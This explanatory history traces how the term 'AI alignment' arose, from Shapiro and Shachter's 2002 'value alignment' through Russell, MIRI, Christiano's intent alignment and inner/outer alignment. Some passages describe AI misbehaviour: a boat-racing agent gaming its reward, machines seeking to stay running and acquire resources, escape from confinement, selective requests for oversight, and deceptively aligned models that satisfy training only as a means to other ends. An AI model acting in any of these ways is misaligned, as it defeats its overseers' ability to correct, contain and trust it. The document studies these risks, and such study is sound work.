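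Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter's training helps to explain their choice of problem. Shapiro had a master's degree in artificial intelligence from MIT and a doctorate in management science and engineering from Stanford, according to SERC's *Daniel Shapiro*, a profile from an American systems engineering centre. Shachter worked on decision analysis in the same Stanford department. They presented the paper at a symposium whose programme, AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, also lists a talk on safe reinforcement learning control using Lyapunov design, a control-theory method for proving that a system stays stable. Shapiro and Shachter, however, described their own problem in economic terms. Economics is therefore the likelier source of their "alignment", although their summary does not say where they found the word. None of this shows whether the paper was known to Stuart Russell or the Machine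 Intelligence Research Institute, which later worked on AI alignment.

An employer and an employee can usually both see whether their shop is full of customers, but a user and a machine may not be able to sense the same things. A passenger in a self-driving taxi cares about feeling sick, but the taxi has no sensor for nausea and can sense only speeds, distances and its own movements. Telling the taxi to avoid making the passenger sick would be useless, because nothing in its program corresponds to sickness.

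In *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (2003), Shapiro and Gervasio explained how to bridge this gap, crediting the result to Shapiro's 2001 work. They named two conditions, structural alignment and functional alignment. Structural alignment means that the agent can affect the user's welfare only through features the agent also takes into account. Functional alignment means that the agent always chooses the action the user would prefer. Once structural alignment is in place, a designer can achieve functional alignment by setting the agent's rewards correctly.

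Let *x* be what the agent perceives, *y* what the user cares about and *U*(*y*) the user's utility, a number for how good the result is. For every *x*, the designer sets the agent's reward at the average utility the user can expect in that situation:

*R*(*x*) = expected *U*(*y*), given *x*.

Under structural alignment, once we know *x*, knowing which action led to it reveals nothing more about *y*. An action's expected reward therefore equals its expected utility, so an agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward also picks the one with the highest expected utility.

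Suppose our passenger loses 20 points by getting sick and 1 point for each minute of delay. The chance of sickness is 40 per cent with frequent lane changes and braking, and 10 per cent with few. The taxi senses its manoeuvres and its delay. A fast, jerky drive with no delay has a reward of 0.4 × (−20), or −8. A smooth drive that arrives four minutes late has a reward of 0.1 × (−20) − 4, or −6. The taxi therefore drives smoothly, as the passenger would wish.

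A winding back road, added to the example, needs no lane changes or hard braking and gets the passenger there on time, but it makes 60 per cent of passengers sick. The taxi cannot distinguish this road from a smooth drive without delay, so it values the road at 0.1 × (−20), or −2, and takes it. The true expected value for the passenger is −12. Structural alignment has failed because the bends affect the passenger and the taxi does not take them into account. The designer can restore it by adding a sensor for sideways acceleration as a stand-in for nausea, which Shapiro and Gervasio called a surrogate. With this sensor and a new reward of −12 for winding roads, the taxi returns to the smooth drive.

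Shapiro and Shachter's proof was constructive, meaning it showed how to create the conditions for trust and not just that they could exist. Creating them is always possible because *x* can, if necessary, include everything the agent observes and does. Every action is then part of *x*, so it cannot have an effect that bypasses *x*.

One drawback is the number of judgements the designer needs from the user. An agent with ten on-off sensors can perceive 1,024 situations at any moment, and there are over a billion possible sequences of three such moments. Shapiro and Gervasio admitted that the task "can become quite large" without good surrogates. Because the rewards are averages, a designer who measured sickness among adults would set the wrong rewards for a taxi full of children. The proof also assumes that the user knows how good each result would be.

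If the designer gets all this right, the agent comes with what Shapiro and Gervasio called the "be all you can be" guarantee: it will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and the user knows this before the agent has learned anything from its environment. The guarantee does not cover competence, so a taxi that can only drive in circles could be perfectly aligned and still never reach the airport. Shapiro and Shachter ended their paper with distinctions that would help a principal rank agents by how well they could be expected to behave.

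Shapiro and Gervasio also found that small changes to the reward produced quite different drivers. They simulated a three-lane motorway with several hundred cars, one of which could learn. All the learning cars used the same driving skill, which included emergency braking to prevent collisions, but each had its own reward. The "safe" driver lost points whenever the time to a potential crash shortened, and learned to keep the longest following distance. The "goldfish" driver lost points for speeding up, slowing down or changing lanes, as if carrying a fishbowl. It learned to avoid manoeuvres and ended up with the shortest following distance, because a driver who resists changing speed creeps up on the car in front. This behaviour followed from the reward as written, but someone who also wanted a safe journey might have objected to it.

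In a 2004 paper, Shapiro argued that the risk that kept people from using autonomous systems was mainly a problem of communication, and that an agent with a better representation of the user's interests would make choices without unintended effects. He set out to turn the goal of aligning an agent's objective function with human utility into a practical method for building agents that provably act in their users' interests. That goal combines the word "align" with the control engineer's objective function. His approach began with economics but departs from it because the designer decides what the agent wants, whereas an employer who pays a bonus relies on the employee already wanting money.

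### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell wrote *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* with Gillian Hadfield, who works in law and economics. The paper explicitly compares AI alignment with principal-agent problems, and the published version (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) lists "value alignment" and "principal-agent problems" among its keywords. AI researchers already called their problem alignment by 2018, so the paper cannot be the source of the name.

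Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield begin their comparison with a contract that specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly, but nobody can write one. They give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties do not intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

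A reward function has the same gaps. Its designer may fail to think of a situation, may find it too expensive to work out what the reward should be, or may not know how to express the reward in a form the system can learn. When OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, the agent circled a group of targets and did not finish the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that such mistakes are routine and largely unavoidable, so researchers should study how to design rewards they know to be incomplete. Selling the project to the agent would correspond to giving a robot the true human utility function, which the designer cannot write down. A partial version might base a photo-tagging system's reward on the wider results of its work, such as advertising income and bad publicity, as well as on correct tags.

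Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledged that the comparison has an obvious weakness, because human agents have interests of their own, while an AI agent's goal comes from its designer. In his slides, Hadfield-Menell traces misalignment between people to their differing objectives, and misalignment in AI mainly to extrapolation, where a reward that suits the cases its designer considered gives the wrong answer in others. In his dissertation, he calls an autonomous agent's preferences "much more of a blank slate". He and Hadfield replied that the conflict begins once the agent starts to act on a faulty reward, because the human and the machine are then trying to do well by different standards, even though nobody intended it.

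Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggested uses for more advanced results, which they called speculative. A principal may have the formal right to overrule an agent but lack the information to do so sensibly. In a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to learn about the job, so a principal can sometimes do better by staying uninformed. The prospect of being overruled might similarly discourage a powerful AI system from sharing what it knows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggested that a system's willingness to ask for human input could reveal how well aligned it is, since a badly aligned system loses more by being corrected. But they recognized that such a system could ask often about matters on which it agrees with people and keep quiet about the rest.

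Their main argument concerns a robot that earns 1 for each box it moves and finds a vase in its path. It can move five boxes an hour by knocking the vase over or four by going round, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker on the same pay would also earn more by taking the direct route, but she goes round. If the vase is worth 30 and she expects to pay for it, knocking it over leaves her with −25 instead of 4. She may also fear losing her job or feel ashamed. Her written contract does not mention vases, but law and custom supply the missing term, and both she and her employer know this when they sign.

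The economists' sense of alignment connects here with the sociologists' second one, because the worker fills the gap in her contract by asking what others would expect of her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield believed that any robust solution for AI would need outside support of this kind. They thought that programming in a particular community's norms would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical supplies, the vase hardly matters, unless it is sacred to the patients, and the robot would have to be able to find out which situation it was in.

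A contract also has known parties, whereas an AI system may affect many people who never agreed to anything. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the principal-agent framework to argue that alignment is a question of governance. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Answering him requires a tolerance (how much misalignment is acceptable) and a reference (whose interests count). For example, a photo-tagging system might satisfy the company that owns it but insult the people in the pictures.

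## How the problem came to be called AI alignment

Shapiro and Shachter used the phrase "value alignment" in 2002, but it attracted little notice. The present name dates from the last three months of 2014, when Stuart Russell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, both started using it. Dated documents record most of what happened, but the evidence for who thought of the name first is largely people's memories.

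### Friendly AI and the control problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky called the subject Friendly AI. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 said its mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky (2001) treated the idea at book length in *Creating Friendly AI*, releasing version 1.0 on 15 June of that year. He defined Friendly AI as the study of how to get actions that benefit humans and don't harm them from systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The 2009 edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, discusses friendly AI and cites Yudkowsky.

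Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized another name, the control problem. *AI control problem* (2020), a copy of the Wikipedia article, describes the problem as the question of what programmers can do beforehand to stop a superintelligent system from misbehaving catastrophically. They have to act beforehand because such a system would probably plan better than the people trying to regain control of it.

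MIRI's papers from before 2014 sometimes mention AI that is "aligned" with human values, but this was one wording among many, and nobody there yet used the word as the name of a problem.

### Russell's reply to Lanier

On 14 November 2014 the website Edge, which publishes conversations among scientists and writers, posted *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014) argued that the algorithms were useful but that the mythology around them was harmful. He said that if somebody made cheap drones that could kill people, it would hardly matter whether terrorists or a program directed them, so worrying about the program distracts us from the drones. Edge's editor, John Brockman, invited comments, and Russell was among those who replied.

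In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) argued that the main worry was machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, not machine consciousness. Decisions are judged by a utility function, presumably supplied by a human designer, that "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". He added that a capable machine will try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help it with its task.

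He added, from the mathematics of optimisation, that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose irrigation software divides 100 units of water between a field and a river, and its score depends only on the harvest. Ninety units might produce 99 per cent of the largest possible harvest, but the software will still take the other ten for the last 1 per cent and leave the river dry. It would have no reason to take the extra water if that water didn't help the crop, so the danger is greatest when the things we forgot to include in the objective are also useful for the task.

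In the essay, Russell called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". In the next sentence, he argued that researchers would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even in fairly simple systems, if these work around people. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford, reproduced both sentences on its website. Accounts of the essay differ on whether Russell used the name "value alignment problem", probably because some summaries include only "provably aligned". These include CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, and a machine-written abstract in an online bibliography.

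Russell explained the problem in one sentence and called it "the value alignment problem" in the next. He did not claim the phrase as his own or credit it to anyone else.

Russell's essay probably appeared in the second half of November. The bibliography gives 14 November, but that is the date of Lanier's talk. MIRI (2014) was discussing the Edge conversation by 18 November, and before the end of the month a reader complained that Russell's reply had come much later than the others.

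### The change in MIRI's drafts

MIRI was writing a research agenda that autumn. According to Rob Bensinger, who worked there, the drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. He seems to have taken these dates from the drafts themselves, which makes them better evidence than a remembered conversation. He also noted that MIRI had used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before it made "aligned" part of the name.

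These dates don't settle whether MIRI could have got the name from Russell's essay. If the essay appeared after 20 November, MIRI had already changed its drafts, so it must have heard the word from Russell privately or arrived at it without him.

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* on 23 December. In that paper, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used "aligned with human interests", or just "aligned", for any system that is more intelligent than people and reliably pursues beneficial goals. The shorter form leaves out "human interests", so readers have to remember what the system is aligned with. They also used "alignable" for a design that could be aligned.

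MIRI later edited the agenda, but this definition was in the text from the start or very nearly, since the Internet Archive saved a copy containing it on 3 January 2015. MIRI's *Revisions* lists a second version from June 2015 and a third from July 2016. MIRI retitled the third "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" to avoid confusion with a newer agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". Bensinger made the list after people discussing the origin of the term had trouble finding the 2014 original online.

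### Who coined the name?

Arbital's *AI alignment* credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem". Arbital is a website of explanatory articles, and Yudkowsky wrote many of its pages about AI. Other accounts of the term's origin come from Bensinger's recollections and from a forum user who had asked Russell about it.

| Witness | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Bensinger | Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014 | His own memory and a later talk with Yudkowsky |
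| Arbital | Russell coined "value alignment problem" | Not stated |
| A forum user | Russell said that he did not coin the name of the problem | Asked Russell at an event the user had co-hosted |

Bensinger's account is compatible with the forum user's, since Russell could have suggested a word to MIRI that he had picked up elsewhere, or one that seemed too ordinary for anybody to have coined. Arbital's account conflicts with the forum user's report if Russell was talking about the same phrase. But "the name of the problem" in that report might mean "AI alignment", which is MIRI's version, and Russell could truthfully deny coining that even if he had coined "value alignment problem". We can't tell which phrase he meant without the exact question he was asked.

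Of these people, only Russell can know whether he got the phrase from somebody else, so a denial from him should count for a lot, but we have only one listener's report of it, without a transcript. Bensinger is the better witness to what happened at MIRI, though he does not say whether he was present when Russell made the suggestion, and he has given two versions of the story. In one, Russell suggested the term before anyone was using it publicly, and MIRI chose "AI alignment" over "value alignment". In the other, Russell and MIRI were both looking for a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem", and Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation.

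The longer version is the weaker evidence. Bensinger wrote it after a brief talk with Yudkowsky and told readers to treat it with caution, because Nate Soares had skimmed it and said that it did not quite match his recollections. But Soares was commenting on an account of several years of MIRI's history, and may not have disagreed with the part about Russell.

Taken literally, part of the shorter version is wrong, because Shapiro and Shachter had already used "value alignment" publicly, in a 2002 title. Arbital's claim that Russell was the first to apply the phrase to artificial agents is wrong for the same reason. He may have been the first to write "value alignment problem", and he probably brought the word "alignment" to MIRI as a name for the problem. Bensinger's versions agree that he did, and no witness names anyone else.

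Two forum users' recollections offer weaker evidence. One remembered Yudkowsky saying that Russell had named the value alignment problem and that "AI alignment" derived from it. The other remembered Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good word for the field. That post, with its date and replies, might be better evidence than all the recollections together, but nobody in the discussion produced it.

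### Did Russell take the phrase from the 2002 paper?

Russell apparently denied coining the name, which raises the question of whether he had read Shapiro and Shachter. Their symposium was on safe learning agents, a subject close to his interests. Beyond the phrase itself, Shapiro's 2004 aim of aligning objective functions with human utility, in agents that provably serve their users, resembles Russell's wording ten years later.

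The overlap in wording is less striking than it looks, because utility functions are standard in AI and "provably" is a common word among computer scientists who prove theorems. The more unusual terms in the earlier work, such as "structural alignment" and "functional alignment", do not appear in Russell's essay. His concern also differed from that of Shapiro and Shachter, who dealt with one user and one agent. Russell wrote about the values of the whole human race and about machines powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

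The essay doesn't cite the 2002 paper, but that is almost no evidence against the conjecture, since a 500-word comment on a website has little room for references. The paper's obscurity is a better argument against it. One count, about two decades after the paper appeared, found only 18 citations. Russell could have been one of its few readers, but showing this would take a citation in his technical papers, a set of notes or a plain statement from him. Without such evidence, the conjecture is possible but unsupported. MIRI's own drafts show that people working on this problem could easily choose the word "aligned" without any particular source.

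### Why MIRI gave up the older names

Bensinger says "Friendly AI" was replaced because the field was becoming established and needed a new term, but he does not say what was wrong with the old one. In November 2014, a reader of Russell's essay suggested a possible reason. Companies would take little interest in an institute concerned with whether AI is friendly, but a firm whose share-trading software rewrites itself would pay attention to anyone who could prove that the new version would still try to make the firm money. This comment came from outside MIRI, so it doesn't establish MIRI's motives, but it shows how the old name could put people off.

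Bensinger recalls that MIRI and Russell both disliked "the control problem". An Arbital page argues that the phrase can sound adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing in a bad direction and somebody had to wrestle with it. "Alignment" was supposed to suggest pointing the rocket the right way as part of building it. The page shows what people at MIRI meant by the word once they had adopted it. It uses the rocket as an illustration and does not claim that the term came from rocketry.

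The same page objects to "AI safety" because it makes safety sound like an extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", since staying up is part of what a bridge is for. The comparison is a little unfair, because bridge engineers do have safety margins and inspections, but they treat both as ordinary parts of the job. Some people later preferred "alignment" because "AI safety" had come to cover many other ethical and security concerns. But an economist who taught the subject to undergraduates kept "AI safety" because newcomers understood it at once.

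MIRI objected to "value" in the name because, Bensinger wrote, it did not want people to mistake the value learning problem (how a system can learn what to value) for the whole of alignment. Value learning was only one part of the 2014 agenda, in which Soares and Fallenstein asked how to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make sure the agent will cooperate when its programmers correct their mistakes. It falls under the second question and is one of the shortest parts of the agenda, at about a page, compared with about six for the design of reliable agents.

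Bensinger also found "value alignment" confusing because it can suggest that people and machines each have values and that the task is to bring the two sets together. In ordinary speech, values are something people have, and he thought "goals" or "preferences" were more neutral. Yudkowsky had also long used "values" to mean what humanity truly prefers.

Russell's example of a household robot shows why the misreading matters. A robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, but it does not learn to desire coffee itself. A robot that did might drink the owner's cup, or at least compete for it. The robot has to learn how to help the owner get what the owner values. Russell later addressed a related misunderstanding in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, where he denied that anyone he knew in alignment research believed in a single universal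 set of human values to put into machines. In his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, he had already called this the most common misunderstanding of his proposal.

MIRI's circle dropped "value" gradually. An early version of the Arbital page introduces the whole field as "Value alignment theory" or "AI alignment theory". A later editor shortened this to "AI alignment" and added the sentence that credits Russell with the term "value alignment problem". The page now used that term only for the main subproblem, aligning an AI's preferences with human ones. The older name remained in the titles of related pages, including a "Glossary (Value Alignment Theory)" and a list of "Researchers in value alignment theory". The page also lists "Friendly AI" as another term for the same research problem. Together with the 2014 drafts, these changes and overlaps in naming are good evidence that MIRI renamed a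 subject it was already studying.

Russell kept "value alignment" as the name of a topic but chose other words for his programme as a whole. In one set of slides, he listed inverse reinforcement learning under "Value alignment", along with theorems about "probably approximately aligned" learning. The phrase is a play on "probably approximately correct", a term from machine learning theory for a program whose error will, with high probability, stay below a chosen limit. It implies an acceptable margin of error, which most early statements about aligned AI lacked. By January 2017, Russell (2017) was calling for "provably beneficial systems" in a talk that had value alignment as one heading.

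Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which is odd if he disliked the term "the control problem" in 2014, as Bensinger reports. He may have changed his mind, or the dislike may have been stronger at MIRI than Bensinger's account suggests.

### From a research agenda to a book title

During 2015 the word appeared mostly as an adjective or a verb. In March, *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares, 2015) used the phrase "reliably aligned with human interests" on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In April, Quanta Magazine published *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), an interview in which the reporter asked Russell what he meant by AI that is "provably aligned" with human values, evidently because readers could not be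 expected to know.

Yudkowsky used the noun in the title of a 2016 talk at Stanford, "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start". Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, was then writing a blog called *AI Control*, which he renamed *AI Alignment* sometime between 2016 and 2018. Christiano remembers Bensinger suggesting the word by email as a replacement for "AI control".

Christiano also remembers Bensinger explaining that "alignment" was supposed to refer to what Bostrom had called the second principal-agent problem, the one between the developers of an AI system and the system itself. (Bostrom's other principal-agent problem is between the developers and whoever is paying them.) If Christiano's memory is right, the name came to him from MIRI with an explanation drawn from economics. But this was at least a year after MIRI had adopted the word, so it does not show that Russell or MIRI had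 taken it from economics in 2014.

In April 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah sent out the first issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised new research. The Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss their work, followed in July. These gave the name an advantage over its rivals, because anyone who wanted to follow the research now had to read something with "alignment" in its title. MIRI's version of the name had also reached people who did not work there. OpenAI and DeepMind later had researchers working on "alignment". They probably got the word at least partly through this network, although they could also have taken it from Russell's "value alignment".

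By January 2020 the press was using the noun "alignment". Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) used the phrase "the AI alignment problem", less than five years after the magazine had asked Russell what "aligned" meant. The article associated the most promising approach with Russell, and illustrated the problem with self-driving cars so cautious that their frequent braking makes passengers sick.

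Wikipedia changed more slowly. In April 2020, editors renamed a heading in its article on the control problem from "motivation control" to "alignment". Motivation control means shaping what a system tries to do, rather than limiting what it can do. Only the heading changed, and the article was still titled *AI control problem* in November. An editor later proposed refocusing the article on alignment, to reduce overlap with other articles and to match the emphasis of recent papers. By March 2026 the title was *AI alignment*. The article now describes alignment as a subfield of AI safety, alongside others such as monitoring and capability control. This use is narrower than Arbital's, in which alignment was the overarching name.

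Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, published in October 2020, brought the name to general readers. CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* (2021), a notice from the Berkeley centre that Russell leads, mentions that Christian was an affiliate of the centre and quotes the journalist Ezra Klein calling the book the best he had read on the key technical and moral questions of AI. On the podcast The {Closed} Session, Christian gave a short history of the problem, though not of its name, beginning with Norbert Wiener at a time when learning machines could barely play checkers. He said the idea came back through philosophers like Bostrom and then computer scientists like Russell, and that AI safety and alignment took off in the second half of the 2010s.

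## What AI safety researchers meant by aligned

By 2020 researchers had given "aligned" at least half a dozen meanings. They disagreed about whether the term applied to a system's goals, its behaviour or the formula that programmers use to train it. They also disagreed about what it should be aligned with, for example the good of humanity, the interests of the system's operators or the intentions of its programmers.

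- A mistaken assistant tries to do what its user wants, but buys apples when the user wanted oranges.
- A confined system has harmful goals, but its operators keep it on an isolated computer where it cannot act on them.
- A loyal accomplice faithfully helps its user to commit fraud.

### From beneficial goals to the operators' interests

In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". In a footnote to the retitled version, they suggested that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording, because they did not want to benefit people at the expense of animals or sentient machines.

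Under this definition, the confined system is misaligned because its goals are harmful, and so is the accomplice, because fraud is not a beneficial goal. The mistaken assistant is harder to classify. Paul Christiano argued that doing what a user wants is a beneficial goal, even for an assistant that gets some details wrong. A definition that ruled out every harmful step would require the assistant to have perfect knowledge of the world. But an assistant that misunderstood most requests would hardly be reliable, and the definition does not specify a tolerance for mistakes.

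Soares and Fallenstein did not think good test results could show that a system was aligned. They described an experiment in which a search program, told to design an oscillator, used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. The program would not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant. For systems that could do great damage, Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a formal explanation of why the design would work outside the test.

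By 2016 MIRI had changed its account of what a system should be aligned with. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how to ensure that the behaviour of learning systems is "aligned with the interests of the operators". Operators who asked a system for a way to cure Parkinson's disease might approve of a plan to rent computers and search for treatments, but not of one that spread robotic laboratories across the world and damaged the biosphere.

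Part of this agenda dealt with systems whose objective function is slightly wrong. One proposal was to build systems that stop once they have achieved a goal fairly well, instead of using ever more resources to get the best possible score. Taylor and colleagues had in mind strict guarantees, such as "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period.

The mistaken assistant might pass this test, because buying the wrong fruit is rarely a significant mistake. The confined system does no harm while it is confined, but Taylor and colleagues rejected solutions that depend on a system's failure to discover some fact or strategy. They would therefore not accept confinement that the system could learn to escape. The accomplice counts as aligned if the fraudster is its operator. However, Taylor and colleagues also wanted systems to act "without posing risks to society at large", and helping with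 a large enough fraud would violate that requirement.

MIRI's researchers knew that serving the operators might not be enough. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, warned of a "moral hazard of extraordinary proportions" if a small group controlled a superintelligent system, and asked whether it was possible to build one that acted in the interests of all humanity. He also noted that a system can understand an intention without sharing it, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but do not conclude that contraceptives are wrong.

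The broadest definition was on Arbital, where "AI alignment" meant the whole problem of developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. Under this definition, the good outcomes can come from either the system's goals or secure confinement. The confined system is therefore acceptable if its confinement holds and people can still get something useful out of it. The accomplice is not acceptable, and whether the mistaken assistant is acceptable depends on how much damage its mistake does.

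### Value alignment as a game

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley gave value alignment a formal definition in 2016. Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Instead of only watching a person and inferring the reward, the robot plays a game with the human in which both receive the same reward,

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*).

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and *θ* represents what the human values. Only the human knows *θ*. The robot starts with a probability for each possible *θ* and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

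In this model, the robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, and only its knowledge of that reward changes. Any misalignment therefore comes from the robot's ignorance of the reward.

The paper illustrates the game with office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot initially considers every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 equally likely.

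A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, which are worth 1.04. The robot would then know only that *θ* is above 0.5. The average of the remaining possibilities is 0.75, so the robot would expect 90 paperclips to be worth 67.5, compared with 50 for the mixed batch of 50 each. It would make the paperclips, which are worth only 46.8 to this human. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth 1, slightly less than two paperclips. But a robot that interprets this as near-indifference will make the mixed batch, which is worth 50. The human loses 0.04 in the demonstration and gains 3.2 from the robot's work.

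The human therefore has a reason to teach. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves this out because it assumes that the person is simply doing the task as well as possible. But teaching works only if the robot interprets the human's signal correctly. The calculation of the best strategies assumes that the two players can coordinate perfectly in advance, whereas a real robot would have to guess how its owner teaches.

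In this game, the mistaken assistant is aligned as long as it has made the best use of its evidence. The confined system is not aligned because it pursues something other than the human's reward. The accomplice is aligned because *θ* can represent any desire, including a fraudster's. The game has only one human player, and Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors left the problem of groups with competing objectives for later research. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues including Russell, made the calculations much faster and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally. Its stated goal was still for AI systems to act on the objectives of "their human user".

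Other researchers defined misalignment as a quantity. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, compared the agent's utility function, *v*, with that of its designer, *u*, who could be a person, an organisation or a country. In simplified notation,

misalignment = expected value of |*u* − *v*|.

They rescaled both functions to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so that the units would not affect the measure. The expectation averages over the outcomes of this particular agent's actions. Suppose the designer gives four equally likely outcomes the values 1, 1, −1 and −1. An agent that gives them the same values has a misalignment of 0. One that gives them 1, −1, 1 and −1 disagrees with the designer about half of them and has a misalignment of 1, while one that reverses all the designer's values has a misalignment of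 2.

This definition makes it possible to ask whether a system is aligned enough, although someone still has to choose the tolerance. It also distinguishes between kinds of misunderstanding. An assistant whose utility function gives a high value to apples is misaligned, but one whose function gives a high value to whatever the user wants is aligned, even if it is wrong about the user's taste in fruit.

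In slides from September 2020, Russell called his approach "provably beneficial AI" and the game an "assistance game". The robot's goal is to satisfy human preferences, but the robot is uncertain what they are, and human behaviour provides evidence about them. He distinguished intelligent machines, whose actions can be expected to achieve their own objectives, from beneficial ones, whose actions can be expected to achieve ours.

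Russell does not seem to have explained publicly why he preferred the new names. He may have chosen them because "assistance", unlike "value alignment", does not suggest that a robot should share its owner's preferences, such as a taste for coffee. "Assistance" is still in use, and Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists the approach as a continuing line of research, with recent work on agents built from language models.

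### Intent alignment

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defined an AI system, A, as aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano later called this intent alignment to distinguish it from broader uses of the word.

The apples and oranges are Christiano's own example, and he used a distinction from philosophy to explain why the assistant is aligned. He meant "trying to do what H wants" *de dicto*, as a description of the assistant's own aim, which is to do whatever H wants. Read *de re*, the phrase refers to the particular thing H wants, which is oranges, and the assistant is not trying to buy those. Knowing more about H would make the assistant better at its job but no more aligned. An aligned assistant would also decide when to ask H a question, and it could decide wrongly. It could even build a misaligned AI system by mistake.

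Confining an AI does not make it aligned in this sense. Christiano treated confinement as part of Bostrom's control problem, which includes coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's. Alignment avoids that difference, so an AI accomplice that shares a fraudster's preferences is aligned with the fraudster.

Christiano's later wording makes it less clear whose wishes count. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described intent alignment as an AI trying to do what "you" want, then as one trying to do what "we" want. His typical bad case was an AI at cross purposes with humanity, which might want paperclips while people want to flourish. An AI acting as a fraudster's accomplice would fit the first description, with the fraudster as "you", but not the second.

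Christiano admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise". It is hard to determine what a program is trying to do, and he did not think one could simply look at its training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, for example, but that doesn't mean people are trying to have as many children as possible. He found "what H wants" even harder to pin down. The definition also leaves out the system's reasons for helping. A system that served its operator only in exchange for something else would count as aligned, but it might stop helping if it got a better offer.

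### Outer and inner alignment

Programmers who use machine learning write an objective, often called a loss function, rather than writing out a model's behaviour line by line. A training program then adjusts the model until it scores well on that objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, pointed out that the resulting model may itself be an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible plans for those that score well on an objective of its own. A bottle cap, by contrast, keeps water in a bottle without searching, because its designer did the searching.

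They called the training objective the base objective. A trained model that optimises is a mesa-optimiser, from *mesa*, which they gave as Greek for "below", and its own objective is the mesa-objective. This creates two possible gaps:

intended goal → base objective → mesa-objective.

Outer alignment means closing the gap between the goal the programmers intended and the base objective. Inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The inner gap is so named because it lies entirely within the machine-learning system, while the outer gap lies between the system and the people outside it.

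Suppose programmers train a model to find its way through mazes. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes happen to be red, so a model that aims for red things gets the same perfect score as one that aims for doors. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the model that aims for red things will go skilfully to the red objects. The base objective, reaching a door, was correct, so this is a failure of inner alignment. Hubinger and colleagues called such a model pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in every new situation.

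A more worrying kind of pseudo-alignment is deceptive alignment, in which a model has learned what the base objective is but satisfies it only as a means to some other end. Such a model would also score well in training. Hubinger and colleagues thought that inner alignment might be unnecessary if researchers could prevent mesa-optimisers from arising.

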